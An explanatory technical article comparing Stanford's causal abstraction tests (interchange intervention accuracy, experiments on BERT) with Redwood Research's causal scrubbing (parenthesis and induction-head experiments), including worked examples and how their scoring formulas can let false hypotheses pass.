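- i is an intervention on the network, a list of variables and the values to hold them at. Giving the network an input counts as an intervention too, because it fixes the input variables.
- L[i] is the network with those values held fixed, and Solve gives the value of every variable in the resulting run.
- τ (tau) translates a full set of network values into a full set of high-level values.
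- ω (omega) translates the intervention on the network into an intervention on H.

For the earlier swap in the adding network, i fixes the input at 1, 3, 5 and neuron L3 at −18. On the left side of the equation, τ translates the resulting run into S1 = 9, w = 5 and S2 = 14. On the right side, ω turns "L3 = −18" into "S1 = 9", and the high-level model then computes w = 5 and S2 = 14, so the two sides match.

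The alignment supplies both translations. It divides the network's variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each high-level variable and one, possibly empty, for variables with no counterpart. Each high-level variable also has a function π, which converts its group's activations into a value of that variable. For S1, π converts −18 into 9. Applying these functions to a whole run gives τ, and applying them only to the groups that an intervention fixes gives ω. If the equation holds for every intervention that ω can translate, Geiger and colleagues call H a constructive abstraction of L under that alignment.

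The translation ω is undefined for interventions that fix only part of a group, or that fix a group at activations π cannot convert. It is also undefined for interventions on the remaining group, so the test never replaces those activations directly. In the "*a* OR *b*" network, node B belongs to the remaining group and always keeps the value of *b* from the base input. If B affects the output in a way that contradicts the hypothesis, the researcher can discover this only by replacing A's activation and getting an output that differs from the predicted one.

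### The procedure

The equation covers every translatable intervention, which is usually far too many to run. In practice, researchers take a sample and compare only the outputs:

1. Choose a high-level model and assign a group of network variables to each of its variables. State how the network encodes inputs and outputs, such as which numbers stand for which word.
2. Pick one or more intermediate variables of the high-level model. Draw a base input, and a source input for each variable picked.
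3. Run the high-level model on each source and record the value of the variable in question. Then run the model on the base input with the recorded values held fixed, and note its output.
4. Do the same in the network, recording the activations of the corresponding groups on the sources and holding them fixed in the run on the base input.
5. Translate the network's output and compare it with the high-level model's.
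6. Repeat with new inputs. The share of cases in which the outputs agree is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

### A worked example: hierarchical equality

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the test with a task small enough to check completely. The input is a row of four shapes, each a pentagon, a triangle or a square. The correct output is True if the first two shapes match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. Otherwise it is False.

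The high-level model has two intermediate variables. Y1 is True if the first pair matches, and Y2 is True if the second pair does. The output is True if Y1 and Y2 are equal.

The researchers set the network's weights by hand to carry out this algorithm. Two numbers encode each shape: (0.012, −0.301) for a pentagon, (−0.812, 0.456) for a square and (0.682, 0.333) for a triangle. The first hidden layer has eight neurons. Four of them receive the first pair of shapes, with encodings (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂), and compute a₁ − b₁, a₂ − b₂, b₁ − a₁ and b₂ − a₂, replacing any negative result with 0. All four activations are 0 if the shapes match, and at least one is positive if they differ. The other four neurons do the same for the second pair. The alignment assigns the first four neurons to Y1 and the last four to Y2.

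The rest of the network adds up the activations in each group. If p is the total for the first group and q the total for the second, the network computes

|p − q| − (1 − ε)(p + q),

where ε is a small positive number. When both totals are 0, so is the result. When only one of them is 0, the result is ε times the other, which is positive. When neither is 0, the result is negative, and the network replaces it with 0. A positive result therefore means that exactly one pair matches, and the output should be False. (The paper assigns the positive result to True, which must be a slip.)

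Geiger and colleagues follow one swap through both models. The base input is pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square, and the source input is square, pentagon, triangle, triangle. They replace Y2 in the high-level model and the last four neurons in the network.

| Run | Y1 | Y2 | High-level output | First four neurons | Last four neurons | Network's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | True | False | False | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.494, 0, 0, 0.123 | False |
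| Source | False | True | False | 0, 0.757, 0.824, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | False |
| Base, with Y2 from the source | True | True | True | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | True |

The base and the source both give False, but combining Y1 from one with Y2 from the other gives True in both models. A researcher who expected the network to copy the source's output would have predicted False.

One agreement is still weak evidence. Suppose the researcher had mistakenly assigned the first, second, fifth and sixth neurons to Y1 and the other four to Y2. With the same base and source, the swap leaves the first half of the layer at 0, 0, 0.824, 0 and the second half at 1.494, 0, 0, 0. Neither total is 0, so the network treats both pairs as different and outputs True. The high-level model also outputs True, but it does so because it treats both pairs as matching. The mistake shows up with a different source, pentagon,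 pentagon, triangle, triangle. The swap then sets the third, fourth, seventh and eighth neurons to 0, but the fifth remains at 1.494. Only the second total is positive, so the network outputs False while the high-level model outputs True.

Each of the four positions holds one of three shapes, so there are 3⁴ = 81 inputs. Testing Y1 alone uses a base and a source, which gives 81² = 6,561 interventions, and testing Y2 alone gives another 6,561. Replacing both at once uses a base and two sources, which gives 81³ = 531,441. Geiger and colleagues provide code that verifies the commuting equation for this network.

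Of the 6,561 swaps for Y2, 3,645 use a base and a source with the same value of Y2, so the output should stay the same. In the other 2,916, it should change. A network whose output did not depend on its last four neurons would pass the 3,645 and fail the 2,916.

The example also shows how much detail an abstraction can leave out. Each group of four neurons has seven activation patterns, one for any matching pair and six for the ways two shapes can differ. The high-level model reduces these to True and False. Geiger and colleagues break the simplification into three operations: dropping the neurons with no counterpart, merging each group of neurons into one variable, and merging activations that have the same meaning.

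The alignment of a hand-built network is known. When the same kind of network learns the task by training, no one can tell from its weights whether it uses the algorithm, so the Stanford group had to search for an alignment with a later method, distributed alignment search.

### The experiments of 2020 and 2021

The first experiments came before most of this theory. Stanford AI Lab calls the 2020 method an early version of causal abstraction analysis, and Geiger and colleagues described it at the time as "not yet formally grounded". But it already had the main parts: a simple algorithm, a proposed location in the network and a comparison of the two after a swap.

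Their dataset, MoNLI, contains 2,678 pairs of sentences that differ in one noun. In 1,202 of the pairs, the noun falls under a "not". A BERT model trained only on a general-purpose dataset was right on 94.4% of the pairs without negation and 2.2% of those with it, so it was apparently ignoring the "not". After further training on some of the negated pairs, it was right on 90.0% of the rest, even though they swapped nouns that had not been swapped in the negated training pairs.

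The algorithm the researchers hoped to find in this model has one intermediate variable, *lexrel*. It records which of the two nouns is more general, before any reversal for negation. BERT represents each token (a word or piece of a word) with 12 vectors, or lists of activations, one per layer. The researchers considered the vectors for the two nouns and for a special token at the start of the text, which made 36 possible locations for *lexrel*. Probes could read the variable from 34 of them, so they did little to narrow the search.

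A swap could show whether BERT used the information. In one example, the base is a negated pair that goes from the general "trees" to the specific "elms", so the correct answer is "entailment". The source goes from the specific "pugs" to the general "dogs". If a vector holds *lexrel*, moving it from the source to the base should change BERT's answer to "neutral". If the base and source have the same *lexrel*, the answer should not change.

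Trying every pair of examples takes about 7 million swaps per location, or more than 250 million for all 36, which was more than the researchers could run. They instead tried a random sample of swaps at each location and chose the most promising location, the third-layer vector of the noun in the second sentence. They then ran all 7 million swaps there.

BERT did not match the algorithm on the whole dataset, so the researchers looked for groups of examples within which every swap had the predicted result. They drew a graph with a point for each example and a line between two examples if swaps in both directions had the predicted result, then looked for sets of points that were all connected to each other. Finding the largest such set is computationally infeasible for a graph of this size, so they used a simple procedure that repeatedly discarded poorly connected examples. It found groups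 of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. The researchers made sure each group included swaps that changed the output, because otherwise a vector with no effect on BERT's output would pass the test on any group of examples with the same *lexrel*.

Geiger and colleagues calculate that if swaps affected the output at random, the expected number of groups with more than 20 members would be less than one in 100 million. This rules out pure chance, but it is only weak evidence that the network uses the algorithm, because swaps between similar sentences are likely to have similar effects even in a network that does not use it. The four groups together contain 245 examples, about 9% of the dataset. The largest involves only 13 of the 69 more specific nouns in MoNLI, which the researchers take as a sign that the group covers a coherent area of meaning.

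The match between BERT and the algorithm could extend beyond these groups, since the researchers tested only one location fully and BERT might store *lexrel* in different places for different inputs. But they chose the groups after seeing which swaps worked. IIA, which the Stanford group proposed in 2022, avoids this problem when researchers compute it over all the sampled swaps, including those that failed.

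The 2021 experiments applied the approach to MQNLI, where the high-level model is a tree with many intermediate variables. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* explains that the dataset marks missing words with empty positions, so every word in one sentence lines up with a position in the other. A phrase such as "stale bread" in one sentence is therefore matched with "bread" in the other, and one variable in the tree records the relation between them.

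In the earlier example, the claim that every baker eats stale bread contradicts the claim that an angry baker eats no bread. Suppose a researcher replaces the relation between "stale bread" and "bread" with the reverse relation, taken from a source in which the more general phrase comes first. The answer should become "neutral", because even if every baker eats some bread, an angry baker may eat no stale bread. If a vector in the network represents this relation, replacing it with the vector from the source should also change the network's answer to "neutral".

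BERT only partly matched the tree, but a simpler baseline model showed none of the tree's causal structure. The baseline matters because a flexible search for alignments might find some structure in any network. Here the method at least distinguished between two networks trained on the same data. It was also more informative than BERT's test accuracy because it showed which parts of the proposed computation BERT had learned.

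### From one replacement to several

In the 2020 definition, an interchange intervention replaces the vector at one location with a vector from one source. This was enough for an algorithm with a single intermediate variable. The tree for MQNLI has many more, but the early tests still replaced only one at a time. The 2025 definition removes this restriction by allowing several sources.

Single replacements can miss a failure that appears only when two variables change together. Suppose the network for hierarchical equality had extra neurons that also recorded whether each pair matched, and that it output False whenever both groups of four neurons disagreed with this record. The alignment gives the extra neurons no role. Replacing one group can make only that group disagree with the record, so every single-source test succeeds. But if both pairs match in the base, and both groups are replaced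 with activations from two sources where the corresponding pairs don't match, the network outputs False when the high-level model outputs True.

The commuting equation also requires agreement on such combinations, so tests with single replacements check only part of it. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Even the hierarchical equality task has 81 times as many interventions on both variables as on either one alone.

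Geiger and colleagues also allow interventions in the source run. In a recursive interchange intervention, the researcher replaces something in the source run, lets the run continue, and then takes the activation from it. These interventions can be nested to any depth. Geiger and colleagues use them to describe path patching.

### Why matching outputs are not enough

The commuting equation compares every variable of the high-level model, while IIA compares only the output. A network can therefore produce the predicted output after a replacement even if an intermediate variable has the wrong value.

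One example is a network that adds four numbers. In the proposed high-level model, S1 adds the first two numbers, S2 adds the third to S1, and the output adds the fourth to S2. The network has a neuron P that adds the first two numbers and a neuron Q that adds the first three directly from the input. The network's output is P plus the third and fourth numbers, so Q has no effect on the output. The alignment assigns P to S1 and Q to S2.

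On the base input 1, 3, 5, 2, P is 4, Q is 9 and the output is 11. If the researcher replaces P's activation with 9 from another input, the output becomes 9 + 5 + 2 = 16. The high-level model also gives 16, so this intervention passes the test. But S2 in the high-level model has risen to 14, while Q in the network is still 9. The hypothesis requires the network to compute Q from P, but the network does not do this, so the equation fails.

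Testing S2 as well would reveal the problem in this case. Replacing Q's activation with 15 leaves the network's output at 11, but setting S2 to 15 changes the high-level model's output to 17. Each variable in a hypothesis needs to be tested, since success on one is little evidence about the others.

Other errors go undetected even then. If the only output is whether the sum of the first three numbers is at least 10, then S2 = 12 and S2 = 14 always produce the same output. A replacement might leave the network with an activation that stands for 12 when the high-level model has 14, and comparing outputs would not reveal the difference. The fewer possible outputs there are, the more errors of this kind can go undetected. Natural language inference has at most three possible answers, so many such errors can be missed.

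Checking the intermediate variables directly would be stricter but is hard in a real network. π can translate only activations that some input produces. After a replacement, later activations may differ slightly from any that ordinary inputs produce, and π then cannot translate them, even if they affect the rest of the network exactly as the hypothesis predicts. The output is easier to compare because the researcher can specify a translation for every possible value, for example by taking the answer with the highest score.

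## Redwood's test

In Redwood's test, the researcher uses the high-level model only to find replacements that should make no difference. The researcher then makes these replacements throughout the network in a single run and measures how much of the behaviour remains.

### The hypothesis and its conditions

Redwood Research starts from a behaviour that gives a number for each input, and tries to explain the average of that number over a dataset D. The number is usually the loss, which measures how far a network's prediction is from the correct answer. Each input must therefore include its label, and the graph must include the step that compares the prediction with the label.

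A hypothesis is a triple (G, I, c):

- G is a computational graph that computes the behaviour correctly on every input in D. It contains the network and the calculation of the loss.
- I is the high-level model, which is also a computational graph.
- c is the alignment, which assigns a node of G to each node of I.

The mapping c must send different nodes of I to different nodes of G. Wherever I has an edge from one node to another, G must have an edge between their counterparts. These two conditions make c an injective graph homomorphism. Both graphs accept any input in D, and each has a single input node and a single output node. Because c matches input with input and output with output, the counterparts of I's nodes form paths through the network from input to output.

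An edge of G that is missing from I is unimportant under the hypothesis, as is a node without a counterpart. This holds even if the nodes at both ends of the edge have counterparts. The graph I does not have to solve the task perfectly. If it is a rule of thumb that sometimes gives the wrong answer, the network should be wrong on the same inputs.

### From the output back to the input

Redwood illustrates the procedure with a network that receives three numbers and a label. Nodes A, B and C each receive the numbers, node D combines their activations, and the output node computes the loss from D and the label. The hypothesis is that A represents whether the first number is greater than 3, B represents whether the second is, D represents whether at least one of them is, and C and the third number are unimportant.

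Suppose the reference input, the one that the run starts from, is 5, 6, 7 with the label True. The procedure works backwards from the output node:

1. The output node needs an activation for D and a label. For D, draw a random input that also has a first or second number above 3, such as 1, 9, 2. For the label, draw any input labelled True.
2. D needs activations for A, B and C. In 1, 9, 2 the first number is not above 3, so for A draw another input of which this is true, such as 2, 8, 5. For B, draw an input with a second number above 3, such as 7, 4, 1. For C, draw any input, such as 9, 0, 6.
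3. A needs three numbers, of which only the first matters. Keep the 2, and take the other two from a random input, such as 0, 5, 8. A then runs on 2, 5, 8. In the same way, B might run on 6, 4, 3. C runs on 9, 0, 6 as it stands.
4. Compute D from these three activations, and the loss from D and the label.

This run uses no numbers from the reference input. It gives A a "no" where the reference input would give it a "yes", which is allowed because D should represent "yes" in either case. If the hypothesis is true, the loss should be about the same as before.

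In general, the procedure calls itself on each important parent of a node:

```
scrub(node, x):
    if node is the input node of I: return x
    r = random input from D
    for each parent P of c(node) in G:
        if P is the counterpart of a parent Q of node in I:
            new_x = random input from D that gives Q the same value as x does
            value[P] = scrub(Q, new_x)
        else:
            value[P] = activation of P on r
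    return the result of c(node) computed from these values
```

The scrubbed expectation is the average result of running this on the output node for many random reference inputs. Redwood compares it with the ordinary average and usually reports the percentage of loss recovered, which is 100% for the intact network.

All the unimportant parents of a node take their activations from the same random input, r. If each parent had its own, the result would depend on whether the researcher had drawn an attention layer as one node or as a separate node for each head. The unimportant parents of different nodes still get different random inputs.

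Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later considered in a comment on the post whether Redwood could have used something simpler than this recursion. Shlegeris guessed not, because the aim was to get a single number for a whole explanation, and applying every intervention at once seemed to be the only way to do that.

### Treeification

The procedure can combine more inputs than ordinary interchange interventions can. In a graph with four nodes, for example, A passes on the input, B doubles A, C adds A and B, and D adds B and C. Three paths lead from A to D: A-B-D, A-B-C-D and A-C-D. When the input is 1, B is 2, C is 3 and D is 5.

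If a researcher runs the graph on the base input 1 but sets B to 20, its activation on the input 10, then C becomes 21 and D becomes 41, so D depends on both 1 and 10. If the researcher also sets C to 300, its activation on the input 100, then D becomes 20 + 300 = 320 whatever the base input was. D now depends on 10 and 100, but no longer on 1. With ordinary interventions of this kind, D never depends on more than two inputs.

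Treeification removes this limit by copying nodes until every path is separate. B feeds both C and D, so it needs two copies, and A needs three. Each copy of A can receive its own input:

| Path | Input | Contribution to D |
|---|---|---|
| A-B-D | 1 | 2 |
| A-B-C-D | 10 | 20 |
| A-C-D | 100 | 100 |

D is now 122 and depends on all three inputs. Stanford's recursive interchange interventions can produce the same mixture. The researcher runs the graph on input 100 with B set to 20, which makes C 120, and then uses this activation of C when running the graph on input 1.

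Separate copies allow a hypothesis to describe the same node differently on different paths. For example, D might use only the sign of B's activation, while C uses only its size. The copy of B that feeds D can then come from any input that gives the right sign, and the copy that feeds C from any input that gives the right size. Without treeification, a single replacement would have to match both. Redwood's procedure follows one path at a time, so it visits B once for each path and draws new inputs each time, without building the tree explicitly.

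This can be very slow. A high-level model with ten layers of three nodes, each connected to every node in the next layer, has only 32 nodes, including the input and output, but 3¹⁰ = 59,049 paths. When a reader of the post asked about this, Redwood replied that the amount of computation can grow exponentially with the size of the high-level model, and that there had been several efforts to fix the problem. The size of the network matters less, because its unimportant parts run normally on a random input. A coarse hypothesis about a large network may therefore be faster to test than a detailed one about a small network.

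### What the random draws preserve

Each input that causal scrubbing draws is, taken by itself, a random input from the dataset. Similarly, if someone picks a random resident of a town and then a random resident of the same age, the second person is equally likely to be anyone in the town. Scrubbing therefore gives every node of the high-level model each combination of values from its parents as often as the node would normally receive it. In Redwood's example, if the first two numbers are both above 3 in 30% of the dataset, D receives "yes" from both A and B in 30% of scrubbed runs.

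Other ways of choosing inputs for the separate paths would also meet this condition. Chan and colleagues show that causal scrubbing chooses them in the most random way possible, the one with maximum entropy. The inputs on different paths keep the relationships that the hypothesis treats as important and are otherwise as unrelated as they can be. The proof works from the output towards the inputs, one node at a time. It relies on the fact that once a node's value is fixed, the inputs drawn to produce that value are independent of those in the rest of the tree.

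The hypothesis determines how thoroughly researchers must scrub the network. However, the most random replacement does not always do the most damage, so some false hypotheses pass the test.

### The parenthesis checker

Redwood's researchers first tried the method on the transformer that classifies strings of parentheses. It has three layers with two attention heads each. The researchers number layers and heads from zero, so head 2.1 is the second head in the third layer. On random strings of up to 40 parentheses, the transformer is right 99.99% of the time and has a loss of 0.0003. The team had already worked out an explanation of it by other means, and now turned this into three claims:

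- **Claim 1:** Only three heads pass important information directly to the output: heads 1.0 and 2.0, which check for equal counts and an opening parenthesis at the start, and head 2.1, which checks that the nesting depth is never negative.
- **Claim 2:** Heads 1.0 and 2.0 depend only on the position of the first parenthesis. Head 0.0 has stored the overall proportion of opening parentheses there, and the position also shows whether the string begins with an opening one.
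- **Claim 3:** Head 2.1 depends on every position, and what matters at each is whether the nesting depth is negative there. The transformer computes this depth from right to left, so it rises at each closing parenthesis and falls at each opening one.

For example, if the reference input is the balanced string `(())`, claim 1 allows heads 1.0 and 2.0 to take their activations from `())(()`, which has three parentheses of each kind and begins with an opening one. Head 2.1 can take its activation from `()))`, where the depth from right to left is 1, 2, 3 and then 2. Neither string is balanced, but each passes the check that matters for the heads that use it. If claim 1 is true, the transformer should still answer "balanced", even with the rest of the network running on a random string.

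Claim 1 by itself recovered 93% of the loss. Redwood's post reports the results for the combinations:

| Claims tested | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 88% |
| 1 and 3 | 84% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 72% |

Redwood expected the score to fall as the claims became more specific, because more specific claims lead to more replacements, often several layers deep. The last test combined up to 51 different strings in one run. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 each used four, head 2.1 used 42 (one for each position, including the markers at the start and end), and the remaining parts shared one.

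The test of claim 3 is especially hard to pass because head 2.1 signals a problem if any position looks wrong. When each position comes from a different string, a single misleading position can make the transformer classify a balanced string as unbalanced. An early version of the claim recovered only 77%. The researchers had assumed that the transformer measured the proportion of opening parentheses to the right of each position, but it also gives some weight to parentheses on the left. Correcting the claim to include this raised the score to 84%.

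Redwood concluded that the hypothesis was subtly wrong in several ways. It might omit some routes that information takes through the transformer, or describe some of the features inexactly. Redwood had early evidence of one missing route, in which head 1.1 detects some nesting errors and passes that information to head 2.0. The team's careful study had produced a good summary of the transformer's last step but a weaker account of the steps before it.

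### Induction heads

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes the other experiment in detail. It used a language model with only two layers, each made up of eight attention heads. If a story has mentioned "Mr. Dursley" and now reads "Mrs. Durs", an induction head finds the earlier "urs", attends to the token after it and predicts "ley".

An attention head compares a query at the current position with a key at each earlier position. This comparison determines which positions the head copies information from, and the copied information is called the value. In the usual explanation of induction, a previous-token head in the first layer records at each position which token came just before. The induction head's keys come from this record, and its queries and values come directly from the tokens.

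The researchers tested this on web text, using only passages that ended in a token after which induction is often useful. Replacing the outputs of the model's two induction heads with their outputs on unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. A hypothesis's score here is the share of that increase it avoids, so 0% means something different from 0% in the parenthesis experiment. All the replacements for a given passage came from one other passage.

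The hypotheses were also simpler. Nearly all stated only which connections mattered, not what information they carried. The researchers therefore didn't need to find inputs that agreed on some feature, and could just run the supposedly unimportant connections on the other passage.

The usual explanation recovered 35%. Tested separately, its claim about values recovered 90%, its claim about keys 79% and its claim about queries 51%. The team described the experiment to some of the researchers behind the original work on induction heads and asked them to guess the result. Their guesses were roughly right.

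The team then changed the hypothesis step by step:

| Version | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Usual explanation | 35% |
| Other first-layer heads also contribute, through their typical attention to the current or previous token | 62% |
| Queries and keys use the last three tokens | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads run normally for queries and keys | 91% |
| Three of those heads act as if they attended only to the current token | 86% |
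| The previous-token head has some exceptions | 89% |

The change to three tokens allows for the possibility that an induction head responds more strongly when several tokens in a row match. In the Dursley example, both "D" and "urs" have appeared before.

The next two changes concern first-layer heads that attend to every earlier copy of the current token. At the word "Democratic", for example, one head attends to every earlier "Democratic". Since the copies are identical, the head's output is the same as if it had attended only to the current one. But scrubbing replaced its attention pattern with one from another passage, where the copies are in different places, and this spoiled the output. Letting these heads and the previous-token head run normally raised the score to 91%, but it meant making a weaker claim about them. The team preferred the version that scored 86%, under which three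 of the heads contribute what they would if they attended only to the current token, and any difference from their real output is unimportant.

The final change was a rough rule about when the previous-token head does not attend to the previous token, such as after "a" or a quotation mark. The researchers call the rule clearly somewhat wrong, because it groups together exceptions in which the head attends to different places, but it added three percentage points.

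The experiment is good evidence that the usual explanation is incomplete for this model, because the model loses most of the heads' benefit when only the connections in that explanation carry the right information. The 86% score is weaker evidence for the refined version, because the team used the score to decide what to change, and the high final score is partly a result of that search. The score is also lower when measured on all tokens instead of those selected for induction.

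### How a false hypothesis can pass

Nobody knows the true algorithm of a trained transformer, so these experiments can't show how reliably the score separates true hypotheses from false ones. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (Scheurer, Phil3 et al., 2023) tests this on artificial graphs with known right answers. Causal scrubbing accurately identified the true hypotheses and measured how wrong the others were, though the paper also reports limitations.

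In its post, Redwood acknowledges two ways a false or incomplete hypothesis can do well on the test. One arises when parts of a network suppress a rule of thumb because it doesn't always apply. For example, Wang and colleagues found attention heads in GPT-2 small that work against the name other heads are promoting. On inputs where the rule does apply, these parts only worsen the network's performance, so a hypothesis that ignores them overestimates what the rule contributes.

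Suppose the rule adds 10 points to the right answer, an inhibitory part subtracts 3, and another mechanism adds 3, for a total of 10. A researcher who has found only the rule will resample the other two parts, which will then no longer affect the right answer's score. The total is still 10, so the hypothesis appears complete although it leaves out two of the three mechanisms.

The other way is for errors to partly cancel, as in the earlier example of two components that always err in the same direction. The resulting improvement can hide a mistake elsewhere in the hypothesis.

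In the parenthesis experiment, the researchers started from the version of claim 3 that recovered 77% and made the hypothesis more specific by dividing the information at each position into several parts, which they drew from different strings. The score should have stayed the same or fallen, but it rose to 84% because misleading signals that had been strong when all the parts came from one string were now weaker. The researchers did not regard this change as a real improvement. Yet it raised the score by the same seven points as their correction to the proportion of opening parentheses, which they did think made the hypothesis more accurate, so they could not have distinguished the two changes by score alone.

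### The proposed adversary

Redwood does not expect any practical test to reject every false explanation. Since later arguments can overturn an explanation, Redwood proposes searching for them deliberately. An adversary, either a person or a program, would add the details that most changed the scrubbed behaviour to the hypothesis. If the hypothesis already included everything important, no addition would make much difference.

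In the rule-of-thumb example, the adversary would add the inhibitory part. The total would fall from 10 to 7, and the researcher would have to find the mechanism that supplies the missing 3. In the parenthesis experiment, the adversary could require all the information at a position to come from the same string, which the hypothesis also permits. This would lower the score from 84% back to 77%.

Redwood suggests combining the two sides' hypotheses by allowing a replacement only if both hypotheses allow it. This works when both sides draw the network as the same graph or as compatible graphs. But researchers often have to redraw the graph to state a hypothesis, and an adversary might need a graph incompatible with theirs. Chan and colleagues call this freedom to redraw "one of the biggest theoretical problems with this approach". ARC had worked on essentially the same problem for some time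 without solving it.

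## How each method turns results into a score

Each test produces many outputs, one for each altered run. A formula then reduces them to one number, and the choice of formula can determine whether a hypothesis passes.

### The formulas

In the notation of the commuting equation, the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output agrees with the high-level model's is

IIA = E[ 1( out(τ(Solve(L[i]))) = out(Solve(H[ω(i)])) ) ], with i drawn from P.

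P is the distribution the researcher draws interventions from, and "out" keeps only the output variable. The term 1(…) is 1 if the equation inside it holds and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over the draws. If every source input is the same as its base input, the replacements change nothing, and IIA is the share of ordinary inputs on which the two models agree.

The Stanford group treats IIA as a special case of a more general score. A researcher can replace the yes-or-no comparison with a distance between the two results, or replace the average with another statistic. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern used the maximum distance, so the score depends only on the worst intervention.

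In 2021 the Stanford group used a stricter measure, the largest set of inputs on which the hypothesis holds perfectly. As a share of the dataset D, it is

max |S| / |D|, over all sets S within D for which every swap between members of S has the predicted result.

Here |S| is the number of inputs in S. Two inputs can't be in the same set if even one swap between them fails, so this measure can be low even when most swaps succeed. A set containing a fraction s of the inputs guarantees success for only a fraction s² of all possible swaps. The largest set in the 2020 experiment contains 3.7% of the inputs, so it guarantees success for about 0.13% of the swaps.

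Redwood's formula uses three average losses:

percentage of loss recovered = 100% × (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − intact loss).

The intact loss is the unaltered network's loss, and the scrubbed loss is the scrubbed expectation. The researcher computes the shuffled loss by pairing the network's outputs with the labels of other, randomly chosen inputs. The percentage is negative if the scrubbed loss is higher than the shuffled loss, and above 100% if the scrubbed loss is lower than the intact loss.

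### Two separate choices

Researchers calculate IIA by comparing the altered network's output with the high-level model's output, whereas Redwood Research compares the network's loss after the replacements with its loss before them.

They also differ in whether they compare or average first. IIA compares the outputs in each run and then averages the results. Redwood averages the losses before comparing them, so an improvement on one input can make up for an error on another. In *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023) point out that this choice is independent of the rest of either algorithm. A researcher could scrub a network exactly as Redwood does and still count errors case by case, as the Stanford group does in its formal restatement of causal scrubbing.

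### Scoring the "a OR b" network

The network from the first section outputs *a* OR *b*, the label is *a*, and the false hypothesis is that the network copies *a* and ignores *b*. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The intact network is wrong on one input in four, so its average loss is 0.25.

Causal scrubbing replaces node A's activation with one from an input with the same *a*, so the activation doesn't change. It replaces node B's activation with one from a random input. If *b′* is the second bit of that input, the scrubbed output is *a* OR *b′*. This is always right when *a* is 1, but when *a* is 0 the output equals *b′* and is wrong half the time. The scrubbed loss is therefore also 0.25.

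For the shuffled loss, the output is 1 in 75% of cases, and the label is 1 in half of the cases whatever the output is. The output and label agree with probability 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the shuffled loss is 0.5. The percentage of loss recovered is (0.5 − 0.25) / (0.5 − 0.25), or 100%.

The false hypothesis gets a perfect score because scrubbing moves the mistakes without changing how many there are:

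| *a* | *b* | Intact network wrong | Scrubbed network wrong | Scrubbed output differs from intact output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The intact network makes all its mistakes on the input 0, 1. The scrubbed network makes the same number of mistakes, but half are on 0, 1 and half are on 0, 0, where the intact network is always right. If the researcher compares outputs case by case, the scrubbed network matches the intact one only 75% of the time.

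For IIA, the researcher replaces A's activation with one from a source input and leaves B's unchanged. If the source's first bit is *a′*, the network outputs *a′* OR *b*, while the high-level model outputs *a′*. They disagree only when *a′* is 0 and *b* is 1. This happens in 4 of the 16 possible pairs of base and source inputs, so IIA is 75%.

The 2021 measure gives 50%. The input 0, 1 can't be in the set, because the network and the high-level model disagree on it even without a swap. The inputs 0, 0 and 1, 1 can't both be in it, because moving A's activation from the first to the second leaves the network's output at 1 when the high-level model gives 0. The largest sets therefore have two of the four inputs. One consists of 0, 0 and 1, 0, where *b* is always 0 and the network copies *a*. The other consists of 1, 0 and 1, 1, where *a* is always 1, so the swaps test nothing.

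IIA also depends on how the researcher draws the sources. It would be 100% if *a* were 1 in every source, and 50% if *a* were 0 in every source.

### Errors that cancel

Scheurer and colleagues call this kind of failure "cancellation". In one of their two examples, the label is the XOR of two random bits, the network returns the first bit, and the hypothesis is that it returns the second. The network is right half the time both before and after scrubbing. They count this as full recovery, but Redwood's formula would divide zero by zero because shuffled labels give the same loss.

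Their other example avoids that problem. The input is a list of numbers ending in −1 or 1, and the label is the sum of the list. The network adds up the list and then adds 2, so its error is always 2. The hypothesis is that the last number doesn't matter. In a quarter of runs, scrubbing replaces a final 1 with −1, which cancels the extra 2 and reduces the error to 0. In another quarter, it replaces a final −1 with 1, and the error grows to 4. In the remaining half, the error stays at 2, so the average is still 2. The baseline, with shuffled labels, is an average error of 6. Because scrubbing leaves the average error unchanged, the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

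Both examples depend on a network that makes mistakes. If the intact network's loss is zero, scrubbing can't improve the result on any input, so the average stays the same only if no input gets worse. Scheurer and colleagues also tested a graph that adds four digits without error, using 24 hypotheses, each with a different order of addition. The correct order had a scrubbed loss of 0, compared with 68.2 for shuffled labels, and the loss rose with the number of wrong steps in the hypothesis.

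In an example from Redwood, scrubbing even makes the network perform much better. The task is to guess the last bit of a number's hash, a scrambled version of the number that the network can't compute. In easy rounds, a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1, so the network guesses and earns 0.5 points on average. In hard rounds, a right answer earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20, so the network answers "I don't know" and earns nothing.

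The false hypothesis that the network answers hard rounds correctly allows scrubbing to replace a hard round with an easy one in which the network happened to guess the bit that the hard round requires. It does so half the time, which raises the average in hard rounds from 0 to 5 points. The average in easy rounds falls only from 0.5 to 0.25.

### Does noise need an explanation?

Redwood compared averages because part of a network's behaviour may be noise, and if every output had to match, the researcher would have to explain the noise as well. Even a network with random, untrained weights gives some output on every input, though it is doing nothing interesting.

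One source of noise is interference between features that share a neuron. Suppose a neuron's activation is *x*₁ + *x*₂, where both numbers are usually 0, and the network uses it as an estimate of *x*₁. The estimate is wrong whenever *x*₂ is not 0. To test the hypothesis that only *x*₁ matters, scrubbing replaces *x*₂ with values from other inputs. The errors then fall on different inputs but are about as large on average, so the hypothesis passes. Redwood wants it to pass, because the network does represent *x*₁ and does not correct the errors. If the network compensated for them, scrubbing would disrupt the compensation and raise the loss.

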